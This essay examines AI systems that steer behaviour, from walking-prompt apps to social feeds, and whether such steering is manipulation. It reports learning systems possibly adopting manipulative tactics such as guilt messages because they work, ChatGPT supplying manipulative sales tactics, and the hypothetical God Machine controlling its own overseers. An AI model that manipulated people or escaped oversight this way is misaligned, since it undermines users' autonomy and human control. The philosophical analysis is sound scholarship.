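# Autonomy and manipulation in AI systems that steer human behaviour

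## How AI systems watch and steer what people do

A steering system is an AI system that observes a person's behaviour and intervenes to change it. Examples include a fitness app that chooses when to suggest a walk, a car that beeps when the driver looks away from the road, and a social media feed that reorders posts based on what kept the user scrolling the day before. Shops, governments and advertisers tried to influence behaviour long before computers, but AI systems can influence one person throughout the day, respond to what that person has just done, and improve with use.

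People disagree about whether it is acceptable for AI systems to steer behaviour. Much of the disagreement is about whether the influence works through a person's own reasoning or bypasses it, and whether it changes what the person believes and wants. Defenders argue that steering helps people do what they already meant to do, while critics call much of it manipulation. Some computer scientists worry that a learning system will adopt manipulative methods because they work, even if nobody intends it to. Some philosophers would prefer AI that helps people reason and then leaves the decision to them.

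### The loop

Most of these systems repeat the same few steps. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, describe them for reinforcement learning, a method by which software learns from trial and error which actions earn a high score. Researchers call that score the reward. The case study is HeartSteps, a research app that sends people walking suggestions during the day. In outline:

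1. The system senses conduct. HeartSteps can draw on the time of day, the person's location and recent activity, the weather, and how much the person has been using the app.
2. It infers a state. No sensor measures "tired" or "tempted", so the software has to estimate such things from what the sensors do measure, or ask.
3. It picks an intervention. In HeartSteps the choice is often just between sending a suggestion and sending nothing.
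4. It observes the response, for instance the number of steps the person takes in the next 30 minutes.
5. It updates. If suggestions on rainy evenings produce no extra steps, fewer of them go out on rainy evenings.

The first HeartSteps trial, with sedentary adults, used a 60-40 random draw to decide whether to send a suggestion, so that the researchers could estimate the suggestions' effects. The second trial, with people whose blood pressure was somewhat high, used a learning algorithm to decide. The algorithm's reward combined steps in the next half hour with an estimate of later effects, based on data from the first trial. Short-term steps alone would have been a poor guide, because people who get too many suggestions grow used to them, find them a burden or stop using the app. The team also kept the probability of sending a suggestion away from both 0 and 1 so that the data would stay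 useful for designing the next version, which means that people using a system like this are always, in a mild way, subjects of an experiment.

Inferring a person's state takes the most guesswork, and some designers avoid it by asking the person. *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention* reports a two-week test of a chat program for older adults affected by cognitive decline. The program first asks a question to find out whether there is an opening for advice, then asks whether the person feels able and willing to do an activity later that day. It suggests something like a 30-minute walk only after these questions, and in the evening it asks whether the person took the walk.

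Other designs rely heavily on estimates. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents the algorithm for ADAPT, a trial scheduled to begin in autumn 2026, in which 75 people will use the system for 36 weeks. Twice a day, Monday to Saturday, the algorithm will choose whether to send an activity suggestion. Its reward is how participants feel about being active, measured by a weekly questionnaire, so twelve decisions share one measurement. When someone skips the questionnaire, the software estimates the feeling from other signs, including step counts. It also keeps a running estimate of how useful the person finds the app, based on page views, survey completion and whether the person is still wearing the activity tracker.

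Liu and colleagues chose a feeling as the reward in ADAPT because digital programmes often raise activity for a while and then fail to keep it up, whereas people who feel better about exercise tend to do more of it later. The reason is sensible, but the choice means that the algorithm learns to change a person's state of mind, which is then supposed to lead to more walking.

A system can also steer without learning anything. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* explains the parts of a well-timed health intervention using the example of a programme for people giving up smoking. The programme has a decision point every two waking hours, when it uses the person's own report of stress to choose between prompting an easy technique for managing urges, prompting a more demanding one, and sending no prompt. It chooses by following if-then rules, which people can write in advance.

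### Systems in use

Steering systems have spread beyond research trials. Google began releasing its Health Coach to subscribers worldwide on 19 May 2026. The coach combines data on exercise, sleep, nutrition, location and weather with any medical records users share. It then sends what the company calls "timely insights and nudges" towards goals that users set in an opening conversation. It can also answer questions such as whether someone sleeps better after exercise. To do this, it checks what recent data exist, chooses a measure and compares the relevant days, according to Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach*. Users can turn the coach off, as Persaud explained in *Don't like Google Health's AI Coach?* (2026).

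Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans in the EU must carry a system that warns distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). *New cars* (2026), a notice from the French government's information site Service Public, describes how the system works. A camera behind the steering wheel watches the driver, and the system infers whether they are paying attention. It intervenes by a fixed rule, sounding an alert after more than six seconds of inattention at speeds between 20 and 50 km/h. The system turns on every time the car starts, but the driver may switch it off for that journey.

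At work, AI systems may steer people through their managers. Durbin's *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (2026) describes headsets, tested in 500 US restaurants, that can register when employees say words such as "please" and "thank you" and share this with managers. The company called the headsets a coaching tool and denied that the aim was to score individuals. Online labour platforms go further. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) describes how they use algorithms to coordinate and control the work of people such as software developers and online teachers.

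Social media feeds probably steer more people than anything else on this list. *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023) treats both the recommendations and the order of posts as nudging. The software tracks what users respond to and shows them more of what keeps them engaged. A system that adapts to its users in pursuit of a goal can arrive at a nudge that its makers never thought of.

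These systems differ in who chose the goal. Google's users state their own goals, the EU chose attentive driving on behalf of everyone on the road, Burger King chose friendly service, and platforms chose engagement as the goal of their feeds.

### Nudges, deliberation and autonomy

Choice architecture is how options are arranged and presented to someone who must choose. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defined a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. Avoiding a nudge must also take little effort or money. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. Defaults are the best-known example. Far more people are organ donors where the law presumes consent unless they object than where they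 have to sign up. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word hypernudge for continuous, personalised nudging that is updated using data about the person.

The definition of a nudge covers very different techniques, as the philosopher Francisco Lara points out in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021). Some nudges simply supply information, like a route on a satnav. Some slow people down, for instance by recommending a pause for reflection before a big decision. Others trigger a mental shortcut that steers the person towards the option the designer prefers, and these are the nudges Lara finds ethically troubling.

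They differ in how they relate to deliberation, the conscious weighing of reasons before a judgement or choice. *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* describes nudges as working on the less rational parts of the mind instead of appealing to deliberation. That fits the organ donor default but not a prompt to stop and think, so it is too broad as a description of all nudges.

Autonomy means governing oneself. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagine a computer, the "God Machine", that lets people act as they like unless they are about to cause great harm or injustice. People under the machine have fewer real choices, but Savulescu and Persson argue that they still act freely. Lara agrees that the number of options is the wrong test of autonomy and asks instead whether the person's own will governs the action.

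One is reflective endorsement. The person must be able to reflect on the desires they happen to have and identify with the values behind what they do. This idea comes from the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, who distinguished ordinary desires from a person's attitudes towards those desires. Frankfurt's example is an addict who wants the drug but also wants to be free of wanting it. If he gives in to the craving, he acts on a desire he disowns.

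The other condition is self-control, meaning enough resolve and confidence to act on the values one endorses. Dworkin is among the philosophers Lara cites for this condition as well. A person can meet either condition without the other. Someone may endorse a plan after long thought and fail at it every evening, or stick perfectly to a plan picked up from an advertisement and never examined. Much of the appeal of steering is to people who keep failing at a plan they endorse. It is harder to say whether this kind of outside help strengthens their self-control or merely substitutes for it.

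### Bypassing and distorting

An influence can undermine autonomy by bypassing a person's deliberation or by distorting their motivation, and critics of steering often fail to distinguish the two. Bypassing means changing what someone does without engaging their deliberation. For example, a customer takes an apple because it was the nearest thing to hand, and their opinions about fruit stay the same. Distorting means changing the beliefs, desires or motives behind the behaviour in a way that makes them worse or less the person's own. If an app convinces a healthy user that missing a day's exercise is dangerous, the user may deliberate carefully and still make a bad decision because they started from a false belief.

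Drugs and brain interventions meant to make people more moral can bypass and distort at once, and Lara raises both complaints against them. They bypass reasoning and make the person a passive recipient, whereas patients in cognitive therapy work at the change themselves, can think about it as it happens, and can stop if they do not like where it is going. Lara's other complaint is about authenticity. People's desires and characters change all the time, but they need to be able to fit the changes into their life story. Some patients who receive deep brain stimulation struggle to do so, and a few become depressed because they feel alienated from the person they have become.

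Many changes to a person's mind are not distortions. Learning a true fact changes a belief, and a good month of walking may make someone like walking more. ADAPT aims to change how participants feel about exercise, and if they come to like it because their walks have gone well, it is hard to see a problem. It would be worrying if their feelings were no longer based on anything in their experience or values.

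The effects also differ in how long they last. If the cafeteria moves the apples back, lunch orders will probably return to what they were, unless a habit has formed, but a distorted belief or desire can keep shaping what someone does long after they delete the app.

### Mara's walk home

In an invented example, Mara has told an app that she wants to walk home from work instead of taking a taxi. The app tracks her movement, spending and sleep, and has a button for ordering taxis. One Thursday she leaves the office after a short night. Her payment records show that she usually takes a taxi after short nights, so the app infers that she is tired and about to order one. The app's response depends on which version she has.

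- Version A buries the taxi button. On evenings when she is tired it moves from the first screen into a menu, where she can still find it.
- Version B sends a guilt message at her weakest moment, telling her that she is about to let herself down again.
- Version C shows her what walking has done for her sleep, by comparing the nights after she walked with the nights after she took a taxi.
- Version D asks what she wanted from the plan when she made it, and whether tonight is an exception.

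The four versions use the same sensing and inference and differ only in the intervention. In each, Mara can still get a taxi at the usual price, and she may well walk home. If the reward is the number of steps she takes in the half hour after leaving work, a walk scores the same under Version A as under Version D, and a learning system free to choose among the four would come to favour whichever got her walking most often.

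## The case for steering behaviour

The taxi button in Mara's app has to go somewhere, and she will order more taxis if it is on the first screen than if it is in a menu. Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, bases much of his defence of steering on cases like this.

### Why Sunstein thinks nudging is legitimate

Nobody can avoid choice architecture, as Sunstein argued in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2016). Every shop displays some products first. Viewers are more likely to pick channel 2 or 3 than channel 150, although switching takes almost no effort. Governments cannot avoid it either, because much of contract law consists of default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise, and people often keep them.

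Sunstein thinks it is pointless to object to nudging in general if nudges are already everywhere, but critics can still object to a particular nudge or its purpose. His example, from Verfassungsblog's *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), is a country that presumes all voters support the incumbent leader unless they say otherwise. This rule would be wrong even though anyone could opt out.

Sunstein also stresses that people can ignore a nudge. A GPS, for example, tells drivers how to reach a place they have picked, but they can turn the other way without penalty. He thinks a GPS promotes human agency by making life easier to navigate, and that many good nudges do the same. On this view, anyone who worries about agency should worry first about bans and mandates, because they take options away.

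Another argument for steering behaviour is that it can improve people's welfare. Thaler and Sunstein's stated aim was to make people better off "as judged by themselves", so the standard is meant to come from the person, not the official. Sunstein holds that a government that cares about welfare therefore often has a duty to nudge, for example by using a cheap reminder if it spares people a loss they would regret. He makes a similar claim about autonomy, arguing that because people have limited time, a sensible default on a matter they care little about leaves them free to think about what they do care about.

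Most people seem to accept some forms of steering. Sunstein cites a survey by Hagman and colleagues of 952 people in Sweden and the United States, in which 82.6% of Swedes and 76.4% of Americans accepted a company cafeteria that put healthy food at eye level. Support was lower for two defaults. Only 42.9% of Americans accepted making everyone an organ donor unless they opted out, and only 45.7% accepted adding a carbon charge to air fares unless the traveller removed it, though more than 60% of Swedes accepted each. Sunstein thinks people dislike it when designers use their inertia or inattention against them, at least where the outcome is expensive or morally sensitive. This complicates the case for AI systems that steer behaviour, because they are especially well placed to detect inattention.

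### Choice engines

By 2024 Sunstein had become more critical of ordinary nudges, at least of the kind that treats everyone alike. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, goes through several that misfire:

- Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people who already have good self-control than on people who lack it. The people the labels should help may just feel ashamed.
- Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them.
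- Home energy reports save people money on average, but some recipients would pay to stop getting them.

In each case, the policy can do harm even when its average effect looks good. Suppose a label leads healthy eaters to skip a dessert they would have enjoyed, and makes everyone else feel worse without changing what they eat. Fewer calories would be sold, but nobody would be better off.

Sunstein's remedy is the choice engine, a tool, usually online, that recommends what to choose based on what people tell it about themselves and their preferences. It need not use AI, but AI would make it much easier to fit the advice to the person. Someone buying a car might state what they need and get back three options ranked Good, Better and Best, with running costs included. Sunstein thinks this would help with present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to the future. In one study he cites,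 car buyers gave a dollar of future fuel costs only as much weight as 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. He admits that other studies find that buyers pay close attention to fuel costs, so the size of the mistake is in dispute.

Choice engines can be more or less paternalistic. One version just supplies a menu. A moderately paternalistic version might show an "are you sure?" prompt or require several clicks from an employee who wants a pension plan with high fees. A highly paternalistic one would forbid the plan, which is no longer a nudge. Sunstein also allows for engines that take account of harm to other people, for instance by including the cost of carbon emissions in the ranking, either by default or only when the user asks. But a buyer who thinks that "Best" means best for her could be getting advice that is partly for the benefit of everyone else. Sunstein suggests that such an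 engine could show its rankings with and without the carbon cost.

Sunstein warns that an engine that knows only a person's age and income may be as crude as the labels it replaces. He adds that language models share some human biases and may have others of their own, and that the people who build the engine may want the user's money. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling expensive cars, it gave him ten tactics, including showing the customer an even more expensive car first. He concludes that the law needs to set limits. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) restates the case in terms of personal liberty, repeats these warnings, and adds that illiberal AI already exists.

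In Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord criticises even choice engines that work as intended. A choice engine is supposed to recommend what people would choose if they had good information and no biases. McCord points out that in practice the engine will be what classifies Mara's wish for a taxi as a bias or a preference. He adds that people get better at choosing through practice. Someone who takes the engine's advice on every large decision for ten years keeps the right to refuse it, but may lose the judgement needed to use that right well. McCord's first point seems to me harder to answer, because it applies from the first day of use, whereas the loss of judgement is a prediction that would have to be tested.

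### Steering people for the sake of others

The arguments so far rest mainly on the interests of the person being nudged. Borenstein and Arkin, in *Robotic Nudges*, ask whether a companion robot might nudge its owner to treat other people better. Their example of a standard is John Rawls's theory of justice, particularly his principle that inequalities are just only if they benefit everyone, especially the worst off. A robot might smile when a child shares a toy and look disappointed when the child refuses. It might check an adult's calendar and suggest volunteering for a literacy campaign on a free evening.

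Borenstein and Arkin set out three levels of control over such a robot. Under "opt in", it nudges only in ways that the owner has selected. Under "opt out", it nudges from the start, but the owner can change the setting. Under "no way out", the owner cannot turn the nudging off, and people who dislike it can only refuse to buy or use the robot.

Borenstein and Arkin make only modest claims about freedom. Owners can decide which behaviours to allow in a robot, which they cannot fully do with friends or relatives, so an opt-in robot might arguably increase their liberty. Its influence is also easier to reverse than a drug's, because people can turn the robot off. Neither point supports the no-way-out robot. Its defenders would have to argue that a more just society outweighs the owner's autonomy. Borenstein and Arkin do not endorse any of the three designs, and they oppose governments forcing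 people to live with such robots. They also leave open whether a robot's first obligation is to its owner or to society, which a designer would need to know.

Persson and Savulescu (2016) go much further in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, where they defend the God Machine. It would monitor everyone's mental states and could alter them within nanoseconds without their noticing. If someone were about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, or had just decided to, the machine would make them change their mind or forget the idea. It would not prevent petty theft, because Persson and Savulescu regard interference with freedom as bad in itself and think only preventing something worse can justify it.

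Their argument that people under the machine remain free borrows from Harry Frankfurt. Imagine a mechanism in someone's brain that would force her to decide rightly if she were about to decide wrongly. She decides rightly by herself, for good reasons, so the mechanism never acts. She could not have decided otherwise, yet she seems to deserve as much credit as anyone else. Similarly, a man who chooses to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked stays there freely.

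This argument works for people whose minds the machine never alters, but not for the would-be murderer. Changing his mind is a very clear case of bypassing someone's deliberation. Here Persson and Savulescu argue instead that any value in the freedom to commit such a crime is tiny compared with the harm to the victim. They compare the machine to criminal law, which also limits freedom to protect victims, but accept that the machine goes further, because people can break a law but cannot override the machine.

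The philosopher John Harris, their main opponent, asked who would regulate such a machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review it and decide borderline cases. But some acts would stay on the forbidden list permanently. If members of the assembly were about to vote to remove one, the machine would stop them, so it would control the people who supervise it. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, also questions whether anything can count as moral enhancement if it denies people the choice to try to be good. Persson and Savulescu do not count Frankfurt's mechanism as moral enhancement either, because it leaves a person's motives no better than before.

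Persson and Savulescu use the God Machine, which they do not expect anyone to build, to test whether people who recoil from it have a good reason to. The argument offers only a limited defence of real steering systems, since few of them are meant to prevent murder. It also gets weaker as the harm gets smaller, and Mara's taxi does little, if any, harm to others.

### Does every frame need a designer?

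Sunstein's claim that choice architecture is inevitable matters more in practice than any of these thought experiments, because it applies to every app with a screen. Koralus (2025) accepts part of this claim in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*. An employer with a pension plan can enrol staff unless they object, leave them out unless they sign up, or make everyone choose before doing anything else. Either default will influence some people. But some defaults are necessary, because forcing people to choose is mildly coercive and would leave them little attention for anything else if every form and app did it.

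Koralus denies that much else follows, partly because the way someone words or arranges a choice often makes little difference. Psychologists have to work hard to find framing effects that are large and reliable, and some of the famous ones shrink with experience. For example, the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more once they own it, is weaker among people who have practice in trading. For many choices, lots of equivalent wordings will produce about the same result.

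Koralus also argues that even if choices are always framed in some way, it doesn't follow that someone always designs the frame. Cities need streets, for example, but the streets of many old towns grew up gradually without a plan. He remarks that calling this urban planning would be as unhelpful as calling the Amazon rainforest a garden. Sunstein does use his terms this broadly, and has counted a steep hill and a full moon among the things that shape choices. Choice architecture in this broad sense is inevitable, but that doesn't show whether a team of behavioural scientists should be designing some.

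To close the gap, Sunstein would need to show that leaving a frame alone is morally the same as designing one, and he has said that the distinction between acts and omissions may be incoherent. Koralus answers that a liberal government needs this distinction because there are many things it must allow.

Sunstein's point that the button has to go somewhere has some force. Once a company knows that moving the taxi button changes how many taxis people order, it can't place the button without knowingly influencing them. But it could pick one place and leave the button there. Version A of Mara's app moves the button on evenings when it infers that she is tired, and the need to put the button somewhere doesn't justify that. Steering systems are distinctive because they watch people and adjust to them, and a company can build an app that does neither.

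Koralus also worries about what defaults do over time. For much of the twentieth century, many employees had pensions that required no decisions, so they had little reason to think about them. When the pension system changed, that habit became a handicap. Automatic enrolment fixes the immediate problem, but it also keeps people out of practice for the next change. Koralus fears that AI would extend this effect to a great many decisions at once, with everyone seeing their options through somebody else's model of how the world works. He has no measurements of this, and people who save time on pensions may use it to learn about something more important to them.

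### Nudges that no two people share

Personalisation was meant to improve on nudges designed for the average person, but it also makes nudges harder for the public to debate. Sunstein's defence of nudging depends on nudges being transparent and open to public scrutiny. Everyone can see the warning on a cigarette packet, so people can argue about it, complain to the minister or vote for someone else. Koralus points out that if one shopper sees a sugar warning and the next does not, they have no common experience to argue about. If every nudge is different, the public might get only a general notice that the AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", which he expects to be about as useful as a cookie banner.

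Lara reaches a similar conclusion about hypernudges for a different reason. Complex learning algorithms generate hypernudges, and Lara thinks these algorithms are too opaque for the nudges to meet Sunstein's condition. Better tools for explaining algorithms might ease that problem, but they would do little for the one Koralus raises, because other people still don't see the nudge even when its recipient understands it perfectly.

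I think the objection is sound about public debate, but it does not rule out all scrutiny. Steering systems keep records, and an inspector with access to those records could compare what thousands of people saw, find out who got the guilt messages, and check what the system was trained to increase. Nobody could learn that much from a supermarket's shelves. But this requires someone to have that access, and citizens would be relying on inspectors for something they could once see for themselves.

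Koralus also asks whom the AI would act for. A health agency may want to show people gruesome pictures on soft drinks, but hardly anyone would pay for a personal assistant that did so. Many public nudges would therefore carry over to personalised AI only if a central body controlled the assistant. He would rather build AI that helps people inquire for themselves.

### How well steering works

Researchers disagree about how much nudges affect behaviour. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) reports that Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and got an average of d = 0.43. This is measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people ordinarily differ. An effect of 0.43 would put the average nudged person ahead of about two-thirds of the people who weren't nudged, which is a large effect for something that costs as little as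 rearranging a menu.

The published average for the effect of nudges is probably far too high. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published studies leaves out many failures. Maier, Bartos and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for this bias and found no remaining evidence that nudges work. Their estimate of the average effect dropped to about 0.04, and the data were compatible with anything from zero to about 0.14.

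The methodologists at Data Colada used the Mertens analysis as a typical example in a general critique of meta-analysis. An average effect across cafeteria layouts, tax letters and pension defaults is hard to interpret, and a value near zero could hide a few nudges, most likely defaults, that work well among many that do nothing.

*RCTs to Scale* (2022), by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, avoids the problem of unpublished failures by drawing on every trial, published or not, run by two of the largest US nudge units, teams that test nudges for government agencies. In the comparison group of academic studies, a nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average. In the nudge units' combined set of 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples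 made worse. I trust the lower figure, which is small but clearly above zero. A government that already sends out millions of letters may find a gain of 1.4 points worth the cost of rewording them. Most of the nudge units' trials changed only letters, emails and similar communications, so they offer little guidance on defaults, and even less on software that adapts to each person.

The first HeartSteps trial, which Klasnja and colleagues reported in 2019, is one of the best tests of adaptive prompts. For six weeks, 44 adults could each receive up to five suggestions a day. A suggestion added about 35 steps to an average of 253 over the next half hour, a 14% rise that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Suggestions to go for a walk raised step counts by 24%, while suggestions to break up a spell of sitting had little effect. The benefit faded over the course of the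 trial.

In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lee and colleagues tested a system that learns from its users. They divided 13,463 Fitbit users into four groups. One got no nudges, another got nudges picked at random from a bank of 155, and a third got nudges picked by fixed rules, based on what the users had said kept them from exercising. For the fourth, a learning algorithm picked the nudges and their timing. After a month, the algorithm's group was walking 296 more steps a day than the group without nudges and 218 more than the group with random ones.

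Judging by those two numbers, random nudges achieved very little and most of the gain came from personalisation, as Sunstein would have predicted. Nudges chosen by fixed rules did no better than random ones. Still, 296 steps is about three minutes of walking, and by the second month the lead over the group without nudges had fallen to 210. The main analysis covered only 7,711 of the participants, all of whom already owned a tracker and 86% of whom were women. Step counts also don't show whether people were better off as judged by themselves. To learn that, researchers would have to ask them, or find out what they would pay to keep or be rid of the nudges, as economists did with the energy reports.

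Personalisation can also go wrong when the choice of whom to target seems sensible. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2025), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed an experiment with more than 53,000 college students who were due to renew their applications for financial aid. In one year, nudging everyone raised the share who filed early by 6.4 percentage points, from 37%. The researchers estimated that nudging only half the students would have kept about three-quarters of that benefit if an algorithm chose the right half. The nudges did most for students who were neither very likely nor very unlikely to file on their own, so it was a mistake to target the least likely, even though they seemed the obvious choice.

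## The case that steering is manipulation

Choosing which students to remind about financial aid is personalised nudging, but it falls well short of what Karen Yeung calls a hypernudge, in which software keeps adjusting the nudge to the person. Yeung thinks this adjustment makes nudging more powerful and harder to justify. Many philosophers share her suspicion that such influence is manipulation, but they disagree about what manipulation is, so they would object to different versions of Mara's app.

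### From speed humps to hypernudges

In *‘Hypernudge’*, Yeung (2016) compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Neither forces drivers to do anything, since they can take the hump fast and put up with the jolt, or ignore the directions. But the hump is the same for everyone, so it slows ambulances too, whereas Google Maps responds to each driver. If someone misses a turning, the software works out a new route from the car's position and the traffic, and gives a new instruction.

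A hypernudge, in Yeung's sense, uses feedback in three ways. It changes what each user sees in response to what that user does. It sends data back to the company, which can store the data and use it for other purposes. It also responds to trends across all its users, so data on Mara's Thursday taxis would affect what the app shows other tired commuters.

Yeung also worries about scale. A speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, but a single change to Facebook's feed can affect millions of people. When she was writing, the average Facebook user had about 1,500 posts available each day and looked at about 300, so the ranking determined most of what people saw. She calls this kind of power extraordinarily strong but doesn't measure it, and the trials of adaptive walking prompts found modest effects. A feed that people look at for hours may well influence them more than an app that sends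 a few messages a day.

The economist Stuart Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, defines a hypernudge more narrowly, as a system of nudges that changes over time and in response to feedback. No single message or button is a hypernudge by this definition, and personalisation isn't enough to make one. One of his examples is a set of text messages that reminded American high school students to apply for financial aid. The wording depended on how far each student had got with the form, but a short computer script could handle that, and the messages changed only at set intervals.

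Mills argues that hypernudges are harder to avoid than ordinary nudges. A speed hump has no further effect on a driver who ignores it, whereas Google Maps keeps giving new instructions until the driver complies or switches it off. Switching off a map is easy, but leaving a social network may mean losing touch with friends.

Each prompt in a long series may be easy to ignore even if ignoring all of them is exhausting. This is a problem for Sunstein's reply that people can always ignore a nudge.

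Hypernudges are also harder to understand. Mills imagines a feed that scores each post as Ax + By + Cz, where x is the number of likes, y is how recent the post is and z is how similar it is to things the user liked before. Even if users could set the weights A, B and C, they wouldn't know how the platform measures similarity, and other people's likes would keep changing the scores. Real feeds use many more than three variables.

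### Yeung's argument from rights

Yeung's main objection starts from the liberal idea that adults are entitled to run their own lives. Ideally, a competent and well-informed person decides by reasoning and can justify the decision with reasons she endorses. Many nudges exploit weaknesses in people's reasoning, which Yeung sees as a form of deception that shows contempt for them, even if the purpose is good.

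The purpose of the steering may also be bad, or at least not the user's own. Yeung discusses an experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people to find out whether moods spread online. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer themselves. Facebook claimed that users had agreed to this by accepting its terms of service. Yeung replies that users could not reasonably have expected the experiment, and that Facebook probably hadn't thought of it when it wrote the terms.

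Yeung also argues that this sort of agreement covers the wrong thing. People have a right to control their personal data and a separate right not to be deceived. Someone who accepts a privacy policy gives up the first right at most. To give up the second, they would have to agree to the technique itself. Yeung imagines a cafeteria with a sign at the door explaining that it puts healthy food at the front so that customers are more likely to choose it. The sign might make the nudge acceptable, but she expects it would also make the nudge less effective.

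Yeung may be wrong about how transparency affects a nudge's effectiveness. Mills cites several studies in which nudges still worked when they were transparent, though he knows of none that tested a hypernudge. If the finding holds for steering systems, companies have less excuse for hiding what they do. It would also mean that these systems can influence people who know they are being steered.

Yeung thinks that an argument based on rights and consent is incomplete. If a platform told its users everything and they agreed, a liberal would have no reason to object, even to a feed built to keep them scrolling. But what people see every day helps to shape who they become, and she fears that constant filtering will weaken their capacity to develop as individuals and take part in democracy. She compares their consent to that of a compulsive gambler. Her worry about filtering may be more important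 than the argument about rights and consent, but she supports it mostly by analogy.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists guilt trips, constant nagging and playing on someone's fears among the tactics that people could reasonably call manipulation. It is hard to say what these have in common. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. On their account, manipulators intentionally and covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in those people's decision-making. The influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to understand what was affecting her.

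One advantage of this account is that it separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, since people usually know when they are being given an argument or threatened. It also explains why people feel played when they discover they have been manipulated. It counts some nudges as manipulative but not others. Susser and colleagues think that nutrition labels are not manipulative, because they are open and encourage people to think, but that putting healthy food at eye level plausibly is, though it might still be justified.

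On this view, Version A of Mara's app, which buries the taxi button when she is tired, is manipulative unless she knows that the button moves and why. Version B, the guilt message, is less straightforward because Mara can read the message but can't see that the app used her sleep and payment records to choose when to send it. That hidden timing would make it manipulative. Version C, the sleep comparison, and Version D, the question about her plan, hide nothing important unless they too are secretly timed to catch her at a weak moment.

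The hardest cases for this account are those in which people manipulate others openly. The philosopher Michael Klenk collects several in *(Online) Manipulation*. A father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. A worker openly drinks in front of a recovering alcoholic, his rival for a promotion, in the hope of causing a relapse. A woman who works in online marketing starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is getting them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

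Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts at hidden influence. They say that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account when they decide. But the daughter may understand what her father is doing and still feel too guilty to go. Knowing about an influence doesn't always give people the power to resist it, and I think this defeats the claim that all manipulation is hidden.

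Klenk also objects that the account puts the burden on victims. If influence stops being manipulation once people uncover it, they seem to have a duty to uncover it, and governments may decide to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. I find this less convincing. A lie that nobody believes doesn't deceive anyone, but telling it is still wrong, and when people do believe a lie, we don't usually blame them. Susser and colleagues can likewise condemn a failed attempt to manipulate.

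### Deliberation and mistakes

Sunstein (2025) also tries to define manipulation, working through eight versions in *Defining Manipulation*. He begins with trickery, but points out that someone who says "I will be just devastated" if you miss their birthday party may be manipulating you without tricking you. So he broadens the definition to any influence that does not respect a person's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". His final version adds that the influence must be intended to affect thought or action, and leaves out lies and deception, which he treats separately.

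By this standard, Version B is manipulative whether or not the app announces what it is doing. Versions C and D are not, because they appeal to Mara's judgement. Version A is harder to classify. Sunstein doesn't regard a default as manipulative if its designer hides nothing and people can easily opt out. But he thinks a supermarket manipulates customers when it puts sweets by the checkout to catch them on impulse, and he has the same worry about social media defaults that show users material they wouldn't choose on reflection. A button that moves when Mara is tired seems closer to the checkout sweets than to an ordinary default.

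Sunstein admits that his definition is a bit too broad. People who talk down to others fail to respect their capacity to deliberate, but they aren't necessarily manipulating them. The definition also has trouble with decisions that people shouldn't make by deliberating. In one of his examples, a girl cries because her mother is going to miss the school play. She isn't manipulating her mother if the tears are real, because her mother learns something she ought to know. Faking them would be manipulation, because the emotion she produced in her mother wouldn't fit the facts.

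The philosopher Robert Noggle, in *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), describes manipulation as a means of getting people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. Good arguments can do that too, so he needs a further condition. In an earlier paper that Sunstein quotes, he suggests that manipulators try to get people to make a mistake. They may trick someone into a mistaken belief, desire or emotion, or use pressure so that the person weakly gives in to a small threat or reward as though it were much larger.

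On Noggle's account, the guilt message is manipulation if it is meant to make Mara feel far guiltier than one taxi after a bad night deserves. The sleep comparison is not manipulation if it is fair. It could mislead her even with accurate figures, because she may walk mostly on days when work is easy, and the easy work may be why she sleeps better. But if the designers overlooked this, they made a mistake and didn't manipulate her. Asking Mara about her plan isn't manipulation either, because it doesn't lead her into a mistake.

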